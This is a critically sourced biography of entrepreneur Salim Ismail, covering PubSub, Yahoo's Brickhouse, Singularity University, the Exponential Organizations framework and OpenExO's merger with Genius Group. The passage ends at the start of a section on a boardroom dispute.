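# Salim Ismail: a professional biography

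## From a physics degree to PubSub and Yahoo's Brickhouse, up to 2008

Salim Ismail (born 1965) is an Indian-born Canadian entrepreneur, author and speaker. He ran Brickhouse, Yahoo's unit for developing new products, became the first executive director of Singularity University in California, and later founded a company called OpenExO. People interested in artificial intelligence mostly know him through his talks, podcast and books about how fast-improving technology affects companies. Ismail calls a technology exponential if its performance for a given price keeps doubling at a roughly regular interval. If it doubles every two years, it is 32 times better for the money after ten. The technological singularity is a predicted point after which machine intelligence changes the world too fast for anyone to foresee. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most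 intellectual tasks, though researchers dispute the definition.

Ismail came to these subjects late. He worked in software, consulting and start-ups for nearly twenty years before 2008, and much of the information about that period in short biographies comes from his own account.

### Education and consulting

Ismail comes from Hyderabad and moved to Toronto at the age of ten. He studied at the University of Waterloo, in Ontario, and earned a degree in theoretical physics, according to his own biographies. A school friend, the blogger Roland Tanglao (2006), backs up part of this in *PubSub's speed unmatched on the Internet*. Tanglao wrote that they went to the same high school and university, though he put them in "different engineering programs", which doesn't quite fit a physicist. The news article that Tanglao reproduced does describe Ismail as a Waterloo graduate in theoretical physics,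 but its writer had interviewed Ismail, so this detail probably came from him too.

The details of Ismail's first jobs come only from him. He says he was a software architect at CSC Europe, the European arm of an American computer services firm, then a business consultant at ITIM Associates in London, and from 1999 chief operating officer of New York Business Forums. The Alarm Clock's *PubSub* (2005), a profile of his next technology company, describes him as a former software engineer who had switched to consulting. This broadly matches his account, but the profile names none of the employers and draws partly on the company's own website.

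In 2001, after the September 11 attacks, he founded the New York Grant Company, which helped businesses in the city get federal money, and he ran it until 2005. By his account, it had more than 400 clients and brought in over $12 million of grants in its first year. That is about $30,000 a client, a plausible sum for a small business, but it is unclear how much the clients would have won without help. For three of those years he also ran a technology start-up.

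### PubSub and prospective search

Ismail and the programmer Bob Wyman founded the start-up, PubSub Concepts, in New York in 2002. Ismail was chief executive and handled business and sales. Wyman, who had worked at the computer maker DEC in the 1980s and at Microsoft in the 1990s, was chief technology officer. According to the article that Tanglao reproduced, the engine came from Wyman's expertise.

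PubSub is short for "publish/subscribe", an old idea in computing. A program sends out a notice whenever its information changes, and every program that has subscribed receives it. John Battelle (2005), a writer on the search business, recalled that Apple, DEC and others had invented such systems years before, but that they never really took off, which he blamed on overspecified code and clumsy interfaces. Wyman had worked on such applications at DEC. Battelle at first thought PubSub was an enhanced version of the news alerts that Google and Yahoo already offered, but changed his mind after talking to Wyman.

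PubSub's approach is called prospective search, which stores a query and checks it against new items as they appear. Malcolm Pollack, a former PubSub engineer, explained it in *It's Alive!* by contrasting it with how Google worked at the time.

An investor might want to know whenever a certain company files a document with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock-market regulator. An ordinary search engine shows her only pages it has already crawled and indexed. If the company files something an hour after she searches, she won't find it until she searches again, and then only if the engine has indexed the new document, which Pollack said could take weeks.

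With PubSub she typed in the name once and got no immediate results. The engine stored her query, which the company called a subscription, and took in a constant stream of feeds, the machine-readable lists of new items that blogs, agencies and other publishers send out. These feeds included SEC updates and airport delays. When the new filing arrived, a matching engine compared it with every stored subscription, found hers, and sent an alert at once, by email or through a small program that ran on her screen like a stock ticker. Her query remained stored for the next filing.

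The hard step was comparing new items with stored queries. An ordinary search engine answers one query at a time from an index prepared in advance, while PubSub had to check each new item against every query its users had stored. Pollack wrote of millions of subscriptions and enormous volumes of incoming data. Ismail told the interviewer whose article Tanglao reproduced that the engine could do three billion matches a second and that, as far as the company knew, nobody else had managed it. If a "match" means one query tested against one item, an engine that fast could check 1,500 new items a second against two million subscriptions. The three billion figure is Ismail's, but Pollack, who no longer had a reason to flatter the company when he wrote, also remembered the engine as very fast.

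By March 2005, according to The Alarm Clock, PubSub was monitoring over 9 million weblogs, more than 50,000 internet newsgroups and all SEC filings. Ismail contrasted it with Google in a slogan, "Google searches the past and we search the future". This slightly oversells the service, which quickly told people when something they were waiting for had happened but didn't predict anything.

How useful this was depended on the user. The communications blogger Neville Hobson, in *PubSub's numbered days*, wrote in June 2006 that he had never worked out what PubSub offered that its rival Technorati didn't. He ran the same searches on both and got largely the same results. One of his readers replied that PubSub's advantage was instant notice, which might appeal to traders. Others valued the site mostly for its lists of blogs by subject, which had little to do with the matching engine.

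PubSub also had no settled way of earning money. The Alarm Clock reported that the company planned to move to advertising or subscriptions. The Alarm Clock thought charging a fee would be a bad idea and saw more promise in outside investment or a sale, since the search company Ask Jeeves had just bought Bloglines, a popular feed reader. PubSub did not find an investor or a buyer before its cash ran out.

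### The end of PubSub

Ismail was the first to leave. Writers Write's *PubSub CEO Steps Down* (2006) carried the company's announcement on 8 March 2006 that he had left PubSub and resigned from its board, and that Constantine "Gus" Spathis was replacing him as chief executive. ClickZ's *Execs & Accounts for March 10, 2006* reported that Ismail described the parting as amicable and long planned. *PubSub CEO Leaves*, by the technology writer Om Malik, quoted an email in which Ismail said he had always meant to build the company up to a certain point and then move on to his next venture.

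Ismail wrote in a comment under Malik's post that he had stopped being chief executive several months earlier. Spathis had become interim chief executive the previous October, he said, and the two had been quietly handing over since. Other evidence supports his account of a gradual handover. Spathis said in the March announcement that he had been working inside the company for more than six months, and the article Tanglao posted in January already called Ismail chairman. Ismail also told Malik's readers that there were developments at the company he could not discuss. There were rumors of an acquisition at the time.

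Three months later Wyman announced on his blog that the company was close to its end. In the passage Hobson quoted, Wyman wrote that an attempted merger "has been blocked" and that "we've been blocked" from selling shares to raise the money PubSub needed to pay salaries and $3 million of debt. He did not say in that passage who was responsible.

The question has no public answer. In *PubSub has about three days to live*, the blogger Niall Kennedy wrote of infighting and put Wyman's own stake in the company at 39%. He thought Wyman's post was too accusatory toward his colleagues for someone hoping to save the value of his shares, and suggested that agreements with employee shareholders might be tying up any deal. In *PubSub Problems*, Joseph Scott thought at least some of the trouble came from Ismail's departure, but noted that this was only Wyman's side and that he had seen nothing from Ismail.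 None of this is evidence that Ismail, or any other particular shareholder, stopped the merger.

Ismail's and Wyman's accounts don't really contradict each other, because they concern different events. Ismail was explaining in March why he had left, while Wyman was explaining in June why the company could not pay its debts. The later fight among shareholders could have followed either a planned exit or a less friendly one.

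After that the company collapsed quickly. By the end of June, people at a technology conference were repeating a second-hand report that PubSub had shut down and its engineers had found other jobs, although Hobson (2006), in *Is the PubSub search engine business still in business or not?*, found the website still running on 1 July. Talks about selling PubSub to another company, KnowNow, also failed that year. KnowNow may have been the partner in the merger that Wyman had in mind, but Malik, who reported the talks, did not connect them to that merger.

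In August 2007 a Vancouver start-up called Something Simpler bought PubSub's remaining assets. Malik reported in *Something Simpler Acquires PubSub Assets* that it paid in its own shares for the technology, equipment and brand but did not take over the company, and that Polygon, one of PubSub's investors, also invested in Something Simpler. Something Simpler's founder, Ian Bell, wrote that he had bought the assets from "the asset holder", which suggests that PubSub no longer held them. The new owners later relaunched the site, which ran until 2013.

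Pollack wrote that PubSub's collapse was "wincingly public" and came even though leading venture capital firms had been queuing up to invest. On his profile at Wellfound, a start-up recruitment site, Ismail calls himself "most infamous" for PubSub.

### Confabb and the move to Yahoo

In 2006 Ismail and four others started Confabb, a website where people could look up and review conferences. He counted it as his seventh start-up. ClickZ's *Execs & Accounts for March 16, 2007* reported that he would remain Confabb's chairman when he moved to Yahoo that month.

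Yahoo hired him to lead Brickhouse, an in-house incubator that developed new products outside the company's normal chain of approval. Yahoo had about 13,000 employees and a reputation for being slow, especially compared with Google. It also wanted to stop talented people from leaving to start their own companies.

Caterina Fake started Brickhouse, though Ismail's admirers sometimes say that he built it. Fake had co-founded the photo-sharing site Flickr, which Yahoo bought in 2005. Search Engine Watch's *Yahoo Builds "Brickhouse"* describes her as leading the unit in February 2007, with its own offices in San Francisco and permission to release products without the Yahoo name on them. Its first product, Yahoo Pipes, was already out. Pipes was a free tool for combining and filtering feeds from many websites by drawing connections on a screen, without writing code. Andrew Newton (2007), summarizing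 a BusinessWeek report on 12 February, noted that Pipes drew so much traffic on its first day, the previous Wednesday, that Yahoo had to take it down for a while. Ismail arrived about five weeks after Pipes was released, though lists of products he launched at Yahoo often include it.

Fake stayed when Ismail arrived. She objected to being called "interim head" and said that she would remain the strategic lead while Ismail took an operational role, according to Search Engine Watch's *Yahoo Puts Addition on Brickhouse*. She wrote that it had been hard to find somebody who understood both big companies and start-ups. On Wellfound, Ismail claims only that he "ran" the incubator, which is accurate. A news article that the blog collaboration360 (2007) reposted in August dates the opening of the premises to about April 2007, so he was in day-to-day charge from the time Brickhouse opened.

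### How Brickhouse worked

The fullest description from the time is *Brickhouse*, by the journalist Reena Jana (2007). Any Yahoo employee could propose a product, and up to 200 ideas came in each month. The best five to ten went before a council of five top executives, including Yahoo's founders, Jerry Yang and David Filo. Ismail told Jana that the proposals had improved. Employees who used to send in a line or two, he said, were now posting screenshots and mock-ups and describing the obstacles they expected.

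An idea that passed went to a small team, usually four to six people working for four to six months, according to the blogger Paul Stamatiou in *a look inside yahoo brickhouse*. The teams worked in a loft-like office more than 40 miles from Yahoo's headquarters, with beanbags, a foosball table and cheap paper screens between the desks. "It's deliberately low-budget," Ismail told Jana. He said the goal was to develop an idea and get it in front of senior management quickly, then launch it and watch how customers reacted. When he was hired, he had planned on four to six new products in the first year.

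Jana's main example was Fire Eagle, a service for sharing one's location. Users or their phones sent a location to Fire Eagle, and other websites could then request it. Users chose which sites received their location and how precisely, and could hide it or withdraw permission at any time. Jana reported that Fire Eagle took three months to develop, about 65% less time than the fastest of Yahoo's typical products. That implies the fastest had taken between eight and nine months.

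The comparison somewhat overstates Brickhouse's speed. A small team at Yahoo's research laboratory in Berkeley had been working on the idea before it moved into the incubator, so the three months do not include all of the development. Jana expected a release in the fall of 2007, but the full launch came only in 2008, after Ismail had left. Still, the figure shows that a handful of people, left alone, could build a working service faster than Yahoo was used to. It was less clear whether the rest of the company would then do anything with it. Jana had already noticed this problem with Pipes, which reviewers loved but which had no clear way of making money.

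### Departure and closure

Ismail left on 12 February 2008, after eleven months, in the same week that Yahoo was laying off about 1,000 people. He said he left voluntarily. ClickZ's *Some Yahoos Jump, Some Are Pushed as Layoffs Commence* listed him among those laid off, and named Horowitz, whose division included Brickhouse, among those who had resigned. The article also misspells Ismail's surname and calls his unit "Brickfish", which makes it less reliable on this point. Ismail's own account is not disinterested either, and the conflict between the two remains unresolved.

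Ismail left Yahoo eleven days after Microsoft made public its offer to buy the company, not after the bid failed, as a common version of his biography has it. Kenneth Corbin's *Yahoo Moves Ahead With Layoffs* (2008) dates the offer's announcement to 1 February, and Yahoo was still considering a takeover that spring. Yang had announced the layoffs in January, before the bid. A wave of senior departures did follow the bid's collapse, as Internet News' *Executives to Lead Exodus From Yahoo?* (2008) reported in June, but by then Ismail had been gone for four months and was on his way to his next start-up, Ångströ. Later biographers may have merged the two episodes.

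Yahoo closed Brickhouse that December. In *Yahoo! Brickhouse closes*, Peter Merholz (2008), a designer with friends on the staff, called the decision overdue. He argued that hardly anything from Brickhouse had made a difference elsewhere in Yahoo, and he saw nothing except Fire Eagle that the company had reason to value. In a calmer second piece, *Yahoo! Brickhouse Post*, he gave two reasons why separate innovation units almost never work. Their products have no place in the parent company's normal release process, and employees outside the unit come to resent a group that gets to invent things while they do maintenance. He preferred Google's practice of letting all employees spend a fifth of their time on their own ideas, which had produced Gmail and Google News.

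His readers raised objections. A former staff member who signed himself Gordon wrote that some of Brickhouse's value was never meant to be public, though he accepted that cutting research in a downturn was reasonable. A former Yahoo employee agreed with Merholz about Brickhouse but doubted that Google's practice would work at Yahoo, because many of the people with ideas there were designers and product managers who would still have had to find an engineer, whereas Google's were engineers who could build the ideas themselves. Somebody who had worked in the same office thought Merholz was reading far too much into the outcome. This commenter said the team had tried to make something new and had run out of time, and that everyone would have called the same decisions smart if one product had caught on.

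Merholz is persuasive on the narrow point. A unit that costs money and cannot show its parent company what it gains will be among the first to close in a bad year, and 2008 was a bad year for Yahoo. His general rule about innovation units is weaker, because Brickhouse was open for only about twenty months. At four to six months a project, each small team had time for three to five attempts.

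## Singularity University and the book Exponential Organizations, 2008 to 2015

### Ångströ

Ismail's next start-up after Yahoo was Ångströ, which he ran with his friend Rohit Khare, a specialist in social and search software. Digital Media Wire dated its founding to 2006 and called Ismail an investor, while SiliconANGLE's *GoogleMe Gets Closer* (2010) dated its launch to 2008. Both dates could be right, because Khare traced the idea to about 2006 and may have worked on it for some time before Ismail left Yahoo and took an active part.

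The idea came from a fault in Google Alerts. Khare had asked for news of Adam Rifkin, with whom he had once started a company, but nearly all the alerts were about a Hollywood director of the same name, according to IT World Canada's *Google expands social networking push with Angstro buy*. To avoid such mix-ups, Ångströ's main service, Noteworthy News, used a person's professional network to work out whom they knew, then sent them news about those people and their companies. PubSub had worked similarly, but with a typed query instead of a list of contacts. Ångströ also made an address book that combined contacts from Facebook, LinkedIn, Twitter and other sites.

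Google bought Ångströ in late August 2010. The Associated Press (2010) reported that Google confirmed the purchase but would not give the price. Google seems to have wanted Khare more than the product. Khare and Ismail had shut Noteworthy News down on 20 August, six days before Khare announced the deal, and said they were destroying the personal data it held. Google would not say how it planned to use the technology. The Next Web's *Google buys Angstro to add another exec to build Google Me* (2010) described the deal as a way to hire an executive for Google's planned rival to Facebook. In *Google Friday buys*, Weintraub (2010) wrote that Google was acquiring both tools and personnel, and thought Ångströ's products could also help its search engine.

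Boulton (2010), in *Google Buys Angstro to Fight Facebook*, described Ångströ as a two-man start-up and wrote that Khare had announced that he and Ismail were both moving to Google. The report is probably wrong about Ismail, because others from that week mention only Khare's new job, and Ismail already had a full-time one. He had signed a blog post in June as chief executive and executive director of Singularity University, and an interviewer was still introducing him as its executive director in October. A speakers' agency biography, NSB's *Salim Ismail*, says that he "built and sold his company to Google". This is true, but the company was tiny and had already closed its main service.

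### The founding of Singularity University

Ray Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University. Kurzweil is an inventor and futurist who popularized the technological singularity in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Diamandis had started the X Prize Foundation, which offers large prizes for technical feats such as private spaceflight. According to Pae (2009), in *Scientists and Google create Singularity University to solve big problems*, Diamandis said the idea for the school came from Kurzweil's book.

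The founding conference took place on 20 September 2008 at NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley. About 50 people attended, according to Ismail's slides, *SU General Briefing* (2012). Google co-founder Larry Page told the other attendees that people needed training in how to change the world. Kurzweil and Diamandis announced the school in February 2009 at the TED conference in California.

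NASA had a limited role in Singularity University, which leased space at Ames. The original announcement listed Pete Worden, the director of Ames, among the founders. NASA (2009) later clarified that Worden had hosted the conference and offered advice, but that neither he nor any other NASA employee was otherwise involved in running the school or had a financial interest in it.

Singularity University had no accreditation and gave no degrees. Diamandis wrote in the Huffington Post's *Founding of the Singularity University* (2009) that he wanted to complement places like MIT and Stanford, not compete with them. The school began as a nonprofit, and its early backers included Google and the venture capital firm ePlanet, which gave $250,000.

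Singularity University also sold short courses to executives. In one year, these courses brought in $1.46 million against expenses of about $759,000, according to Siviq, a website that reproduces data from nonprofits' tax returns. The courses may have helped pay for the summer program, though the expense figure may leave out shared costs such as rent. The school became a for-profit company in 2013, after Ismail had stopped running it.

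### The summer program

The main offering was a summer program for graduate students and young entrepreneurs. The first one opened on 29 June 2009 and lasted nine weeks, though people usually describe the program as ten weeks long. Diamandis had hoped for about 120 students. The school took 40 of more than 1,200 applicants, according to SpaceRef's *Singularity University Launches Inaugural Summer Program at Moffett Field* (2009). They came from 13 countries and were between 22 and 47 years old. In 2010 the program grew to ten weeks and 80 students.

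Ismail explained how Singularity University's summer program worked in New Tech Post's *Salim Ismail and Singularity University* (2010). In the first week, people from the World Bank and large foundations described problems such as dirty water and pandemics, including what others had tried and why it had failed. Students then spent about half the summer learning the state of technologies such as AI, robotics, biotechnology and nanotechnology. They heard which laboratory work was likely to reach the market soon and looked for places where two fields might combine.

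For the rest of the summer they worked in teams on what the school called a "ten to the ninth" project, after the number of zeros in a billion. Each team had to propose a product or service that could improve the lives of a billion people within ten years. No team could reach that many people at once, so students had to pick a technology that was improving quickly and plan around its future cost. If the price of a device halves every two years, for example, it will cost an eighth as much in six years, and a device that is too expensive today might then be affordable.

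Ismail's slides from 2012 give some examples. ACASA was developing a machine to build a two-bedroom house from local materials in a day and a half, which it projected would cost less than half as much as ordinary masonry. Matternet proposed using small autonomous electric aircraft, flying between automated ground stations, to carry goods to the billion people without a road usable all year. Getaround let people rent out their cars, which on average stood idle 92% of the time. Neither Matternet nor Getaround came close to reaching a billion people, but Matternet later flew medical samples between hospitals, and Getaround was listed on the New York Stock Exchange before closing its American business in 2025.

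Ismail counted 25 start-ups from the first three summers (4, 10 and 11). David Rowan put the total at about 45 in Wired in April 2013. If both figures are right and use the same definition, the 2012 class produced about 20, nearly twice as many as any earlier class. Rowan may have used a looser definition or included companies that graduates founded after going home. Neither count shows how many of the companies survived.

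### Ismail's posts and their dates

Ismail was executive director by the time of the public launch. *Singularity University Launches at NASA Ames Campus* (SpaceRef, 2009), a February press release, quotes him under that title, so he started between the September 2008 conference and the launch. Ted Greenwald also called him executive director in Wired in November 2009.

Ismail stopped running the school around October 2010. New Tech Post published its interview on 5 October and said that he had been executive director for two years. INKtalks' *Neil Jacobstein* dates the start of Jacobstein's presidency to the same month; he was an AI specialist on the faculty. When Singularity University named Rob Nail chief executive in October 2011, it said that he was succeeding Jacobstein, whom it thanked for leading the school over the past year.

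Ismail then became global ambassador, representing the school at conferences and other events. Danaylov (2011), in *We Are Already Gods, We Might As Well Start Acting As Such*, called him that in September 2011, and Rowan still did in 2013. Some later biographies combine the two posts. Porchlight Books' *About Salim Ismail* says he spent seven years "building Singularity University as its founding executive director and current global ambassador", though he ran it for about two of those years.

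His biographies credit him with hiring the core team and faculty, setting the curriculum and leading the first programs. The first two summer programs took place while he was in charge, but it is less clear how much of the design was his. The school took its format from the International Space University, founded at MIT in 1987. At the launch, Ismail called that university "a living model." The launch announcement already listed the ten fields of study and credited advice from many academics. After the first week of classes, Diamandis thanked three other staff members by name alongside Ismail. Most likely, Kurzweil and Diamandis supplied the idea and the famous names, while Ismail and a small staff turned it into a working school.

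### His case for studying exponential technology

In these years Ismail developed the argument he has made ever since. He told New Tech Post that people expect change to be linear, while information-based technologies improve exponentially, so leaders keep being surprised. He thought that pandemics, climate change and the financial crisis were all "rooted in accelerating factors".

He overstated this in places. He offered no evidence that the financial crisis had such a cause, and he said of smartphones that "we know exactly how much power those devices will have in ten years". Nobody knew it exactly, since the ten-year forecast is about three times as high if power doubles every eighteen months instead of every two years.

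He was more careful about the singularity itself, and told Danaylov that he was not a singularitarian, meaning someone who expects the singularity and wants to help bring it about. In June 2010 the New York Times ran a long article on the school, which Ismail thought was accurate but too narrow. He replied in *The New York Times explained* (2010) that students spent significant time on the risks of new technologies as well as the benefits. He argued that even if world-changing technologies are unlikely, their effects would be so large that there should be somewhere to study them. This is a good argument for studying the subject, but it doesn't show that a ten-week course for entrepreneurs is the right way to do it.

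### Exponential Organizations

Ismail was already using the term "exponential organization" in 2011, when he began writing a book about it with the technology journalist Michael Malone and the Dutch entrepreneur Yuri van Geest. *Exponential Organizations* came out in October 2014. The book argues that most companies are built for scarce resources and slow change, and that a new kind of company does far better by using fast-improving technology and resources it does not own.

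*Exponential Organizations* defines an exponential organization, or ExO, as one whose impact or output is at least ten times that of its peers because it uses new ways of organizing that draw on accelerating technologies. An ExO does not have to grow exponentially to meet this definition.

The definition doesn't specify what to measure, and *Exponential Organizations* uses a different measure for each company. It credits Airbnb with 90 times more listings per employee than hotels, and the car maker Tesla with 30 times more stock-market value per employee than its peers. Market value mostly reflects what investors expect a company to earn later, so the Tesla figure is a poor measure of output. Airbnb's headcount also excludes hosts, who do much of the work that a hotel's employees would do.

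*Exponential Organizations* argues that every ExO starts with a massive transformative purpose (MTP), a short, ambitious statement of what it wants to change in the world. Google's was to organize the world's information, and TED's is "ideas worth spreading". An MTP describes a goal rather than a product, so it can outlast any one product. It also gives outsiders a reason to help a company that relies on them but cannot give them orders.

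*Exponential Organizations* then lists ten attributes. The first five, with the initials SCALE, are ways of drawing on people and resources outside the company. The other five, with the initials IDEAS, are ways of managing the company internally so that the volume of outside work and information does not overwhelm it. According to the book, four of the ten are usually enough for a company to get well ahead of competitors.

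| Attribute | What the company does | Example in the book |
|---|---|---|
| **S**taff on demand | Hires outside workers for a task instead of keeping a large permanent staff | Procter & Gamble pays people through the Gigwalk app to check shop shelves |
| **C**ommunity and crowd | Gets ideas and work from enthusiasts and the public | Members of the website DIY Drones design drones together |
| **A**lgorithms | Lets software make routine decisions from data | UPS plans its delivery routes by computer |
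| **L**eased assets | Rents or borrows equipment instead of buying it | TechShop members share costly workshop machines |
| **E**ngagement | Uses games, rankings and prizes to keep people taking part | The X Prize Foundation runs prize contests |
| **I**nterfaces | Sets up mostly automatic steps to sort what outsiders send in | Apple screens apps for its App Store |
| **D**ashboards | Shows staff up-to-date figures on how the company and its teams are doing | Google tracks goals and measurable results |
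| **E**xperimentation | Tests ideas cheaply and often, and accepts failures | Adobe gives employees $1,000 to try out an idea |
| **A**utonomy | Lets small teams organize their own work | Staff at the games company Valve choose their projects |
| **S**ocial technologies | Uses shared files and messaging to speed up decisions | Companies use Yammer, a private social network |

### Waze and Navteq

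The authors' best-known example compares two ways of measuring traffic. In 2007 Nokia, then the world's largest maker of mobile phones, agreed to pay $8.1 billion for Navteq, a mapping company with a large network of roadside traffic sensors. The authors think Nokia wanted the sensors because it hoped that controlling traffic information would help it compete with Google and Apple.

An Israeli start-up called Waze, founded at around the same time, owned no sensors. Its users ran an app that reported their phones' positions as they drove. Software calculated each phone's speed from its changing position, and when many phones slowed down on the same stretch of road, Waze warned other drivers and rerouted them. According to *Exponential Organizations*, Waze had as many sources of traffic data within two years as Navteq had sensors, and ten times as many within four. Each additional phone cost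 Waze almost nothing, while Navteq had to buy, install and maintain every sensor. Drivers also upgraded Waze's network at their own expense when they replaced their phones every few years.

In June 2013, Google paid about $1.1 billion for Waze, which had about 50 million users and no more than 100 employees. By June 2012, Nokia's market value had fallen from a peak of about $140 billion to $8.2 billion, roughly what Nokia had paid for Navteq.

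Waze illustrates at least four of the ten attributes. Drivers' phones were leased assets, in the loose sense that Waze used them without owning them. Drivers who reported accidents and corrected the map were its community and crowd. Algorithms turned millions of positions into traffic reports, and Waze used points and rankings to keep drivers engaged.

The example is convincing about the cost of collecting traffic data, but less so about Nokia. Nokia's value collapsed mainly because customers bought iPhones and Android phones, and it would have collapsed without Waze. Navteq's main business was detailed maps, which it licensed to car makers and which kept much of their value. In August 2015 Nokia agreed to sell the mapping business it had built on Navteq to Audi, BMW and Daimler for €2.8 billion, or about $3.1 billion. That was a heavy loss on the Navteq purchase, but still nearly three times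 what Google had paid for Waze.

*Exponential Organizations* suggests that large companies that cannot start afresh invest in exponential organizations or buy them, adopt a few of their attributes, or set up new ventures at the edge of the company, where existing managers are less able to block them. Ismail had run a similar unit, Brickhouse. Merholz's objection to Brickhouse, that the parent company rarely finds a use for what such a unit makes, also applies to this advice. Many companies were nevertheless willing to pay Ismail for help in following it, and in 2016 he started a business to provide that help.

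## OpenExO, XPRIZE and Genius Group, 2016 to 2024

### ExO Works and OpenExO

In 2016 Ismail started ExO Works, a consulting firm that large companies paid to help their staff apply the framework. He then founded OpenExO with Kent Langley. OpenExO sold memberships and training, and built a network of consultants who could run projects for clients. This was a move toward the kind of company his book describes, one that relies on a community and on staff on demand.

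ExO Works later disappeared from public view. In March 2024 Genius Group (2024), an education company based in Singapore, announced a merger with OpenExO. It credited Ismail's team with a decade of work for large companies and governments, but did not mention ExO Works. OpenExO was evidently doing the consulting by then, though it is unclear whether ExO Works had closed or become part of it. The "decade" was a slight overstatement, since the first edition of the book was less than ten years old.

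The main service was the ExO Sprint, a ten-week program that Ismail described with Francisco Palao and Michelle Lapierre in another book, *Exponential Transformation* (2018). The client's own employees did the work in small teams, helped by coaches. Teams in the Edge stream designed new businesses that could grow outside the company, while those in the Core stream looked for ways to improve the company without replacing its business model. At an insurer, for example, an Edge team might design a separate company that pays farmers automatically when satellite data show a drought, and a Core team might use software to settle small claims in minutes.

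Teams spent week one studying new technologies and possible competitors, and week two coming up with as many ideas as they could. They showed them to other people in week three and chose the best in week four. They presented these in week five to a panel of experts, who looked for weaknesses. Teams built prototypes of the remaining ideas in week six, tested them in week seven and improved them in week eight. They prepared a final presentation in week nine, and the company's leaders decided which projects to support in week ten.

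Ordinary employees do the inventing in a sprint, so they have less reason to feel the resentment that Merholz described in writing about Brickhouse. But a project that wins support in week ten still has to find a place in the parent company, so the number of completed sprints is weak evidence of whether they worked.

OpenExO trained people to do this work and certified them as ExO consultants or ExO Sprint coaches. Because OpenExO also promoted the method, its certificates show that the holders learned it, but not that it helped their clients.

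Roger Hamilton, the founder and chief executive of Genius Group, said these consultants and coaches were "in high demand" by governments from Singapore to Colombia. He named Accenture, Unilever, Procter & Gamble, Vodacom, Boston Scientific and Dubai's electricity and water authority among the interested companies. Hamilton had just agreed to merge with OpenExO, so he had reason to praise it, and demand from a company can mean anything from one talk to a full sprint. Genius Group put OpenExO's community at 36,000 educators, entrepreneurs and enterprises, but did not say how many of them paid or what OpenExO earned.

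### The second edition and its evidence

The second edition, *Exponential Organizations 2.0*, came out in 2023, with Diamandis replacing van Geest as co-author alongside Ismail and Malone. The first edition relied on examples such as Waze. For the second, the authors also promoted a statistical comparison of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue.

The authors compared the ten companies that best fitted the framework with the ten that fitted it least. They reported that from 2014 to 2021 the top ten gave shareholders about 40 times the return of the bottom ten. They also reported that the top ten had faster revenue growth, higher profitability and better use of assets, though by smaller ratios.

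The figure of 40 is hard to interpret without the underlying returns, because a ratio between two returns can be very large when the smaller one is close to zero. If the bottom ten gained 5% over the whole period, the top ten gained 200%. If the bottom ten gained only 1%, the top ten gained 40%, which would be a poor result, since the American stock market more than doubled in those years.

The timing of the scoring also matters, because several of the ten attributes, such as autonomy and experimentation, are matters of judgment. Someone scoring companies in 2021 already knows which ones did well, and may rate a company's experiments more favorably if its shares have risen. The scores would then partly measure success, so comparing them with the companies' performance would show little.

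Using scores fixed in 2014 would avoid this problem, but industry would still affect the results. A software company will tend to score well on algorithms and interfaces, while an oil company will score badly on leased assets because it owns its wells and refineries. Shares in large technology companies rose enormously between 2014 and 2021, while oil shares did poorly, so ranking companies by industry alone might have produced much of the same gap. Each group also had only ten companies, so one or two with very high returns could account for much of the difference.

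Even a sound comparison of this kind would not show that adopting the framework improves a company, because companies like Amazon and Google worked as they did long before Ismail described them. A better test would score many companies in advance, compare each with others in its industry, and include those that tried the framework and abandoned it. OpenExO could also have compared companies that went through a sprint with similar ones that considered it and declined. There seems to be no independent academic test of this kind, and no detailed reply from the authors to these objections.

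The framework is still a useful list of things some fast-growing companies have done, and the argument about the cost of Waze's data doesn't depend on the Fortune 100 comparison. But the evidence does not support telling a client to expect anything like a fortyfold advantage.

### XPRIZE, the Fastrack Institute and Rokk3r Fuel

Ismail took on several outside posts while building the consulting business. In March 2017 he joined the board of Diamandis's XPRIZE Foundation. Genius Group still listed him as a board member in March 2024. XPRIZE's website had a page about him in March 2026, but that alone does not show whether he was still on the board.

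He also co-founded the Fastrack Institute, a nonprofit that brings together officials, companies and technical experts to work on city problems, such as transport in Medellín and Miami. The approach resembles Singularity University's summer program, except that a city supplies the problem and has the power to test the solution.

In September 2017 he became a general partner of Rokk3r Fuel, a Miami venture capital firm that had started that March. General partners run a fund and choose its investments. A press release of May 2018 described the fund, by then called Rokk3r Fuel ExO, as a $150 million global venture capital fund. That figure may have been a target, since venture firms often announce the size they are aiming for before investors commit the money, and it is unclear how much the fund actually raised.

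### The merger agreement with Genius Group

Genius Group sells courses for entrepreneurs, mostly through an online platform called GeniusU. Its shares have traded on NYSE American, a New York exchange for smaller companies, since April 2022. Genius Group announced that its board had approved Ismail and Eric Pulier as directors on 16 October 2023. They replaced Nic Lim and Anna Gong.

Five months later, on 18 March 2024, Genius Group and OpenExO signed their merger agreement, under which OpenExO's owners would receive shares instead of cash. The announcement gave no price. The merger still had to meet several conditions before it could close, including approval from the exchange.

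Ismail was on both sides of this deal, as a director of Genius Group and chief executive of OpenExO. Directors can properly make such deals if they disclose their interest and leave the decision to others, but Genius Group did not say in the announcement how its board had handled the conflict.

Hamilton wanted the combined company to reach $1 billion in annual revenue, 100 million students and 100 "Genius Cities" within ten years. He said each of these local centers for education and new businesses could be set up in 12 months with help from OpenExO and a third company, FatBrain AI. Ismail linked the merger to Kurzweil's prediction that AGI would arrive by 2029. He said few people had believed the prediction in 2008, but many now expected AGI even sooner.

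The revenue target was far above Genius Group's actual revenue. According to its *Form 20-F* for 2025, the annual report it files with the SEC, the company had revenue of about $23 million in 2023 and an operating loss of $36 million. To reach $1 billion in ten years, revenue would have had to grow by about 46% every year. Instead it fell to about $8 million in 2024. Some of the fall came from businesses that the company had spun off or was closing, but revenue from its adult courses fell too.

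Hamilton also said that Genius Group had launched GeniusU using the principles of Ismail's framework. The platform had attracted 5.4 million users by March 2024. Even if all of the group's 2023 revenue had come from them, it would have amounted to little more than $4 each. GeniusU is only one small test case and cannot settle whether the framework works, but it does show that a community can grow very large without earning much money, a possibility that *Exponential Organizations* says little about.

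### The boardroom fight

Six months after the merger announcement, Genius Group's board split over FatBrain. Michael Moe, one of the leaders of LZG International, the company behind FatBrain, was also chairman of Genius Group. Most public information about the dispute comes from notices that Genius Group filed with the SEC. Hamilton signed the first two.

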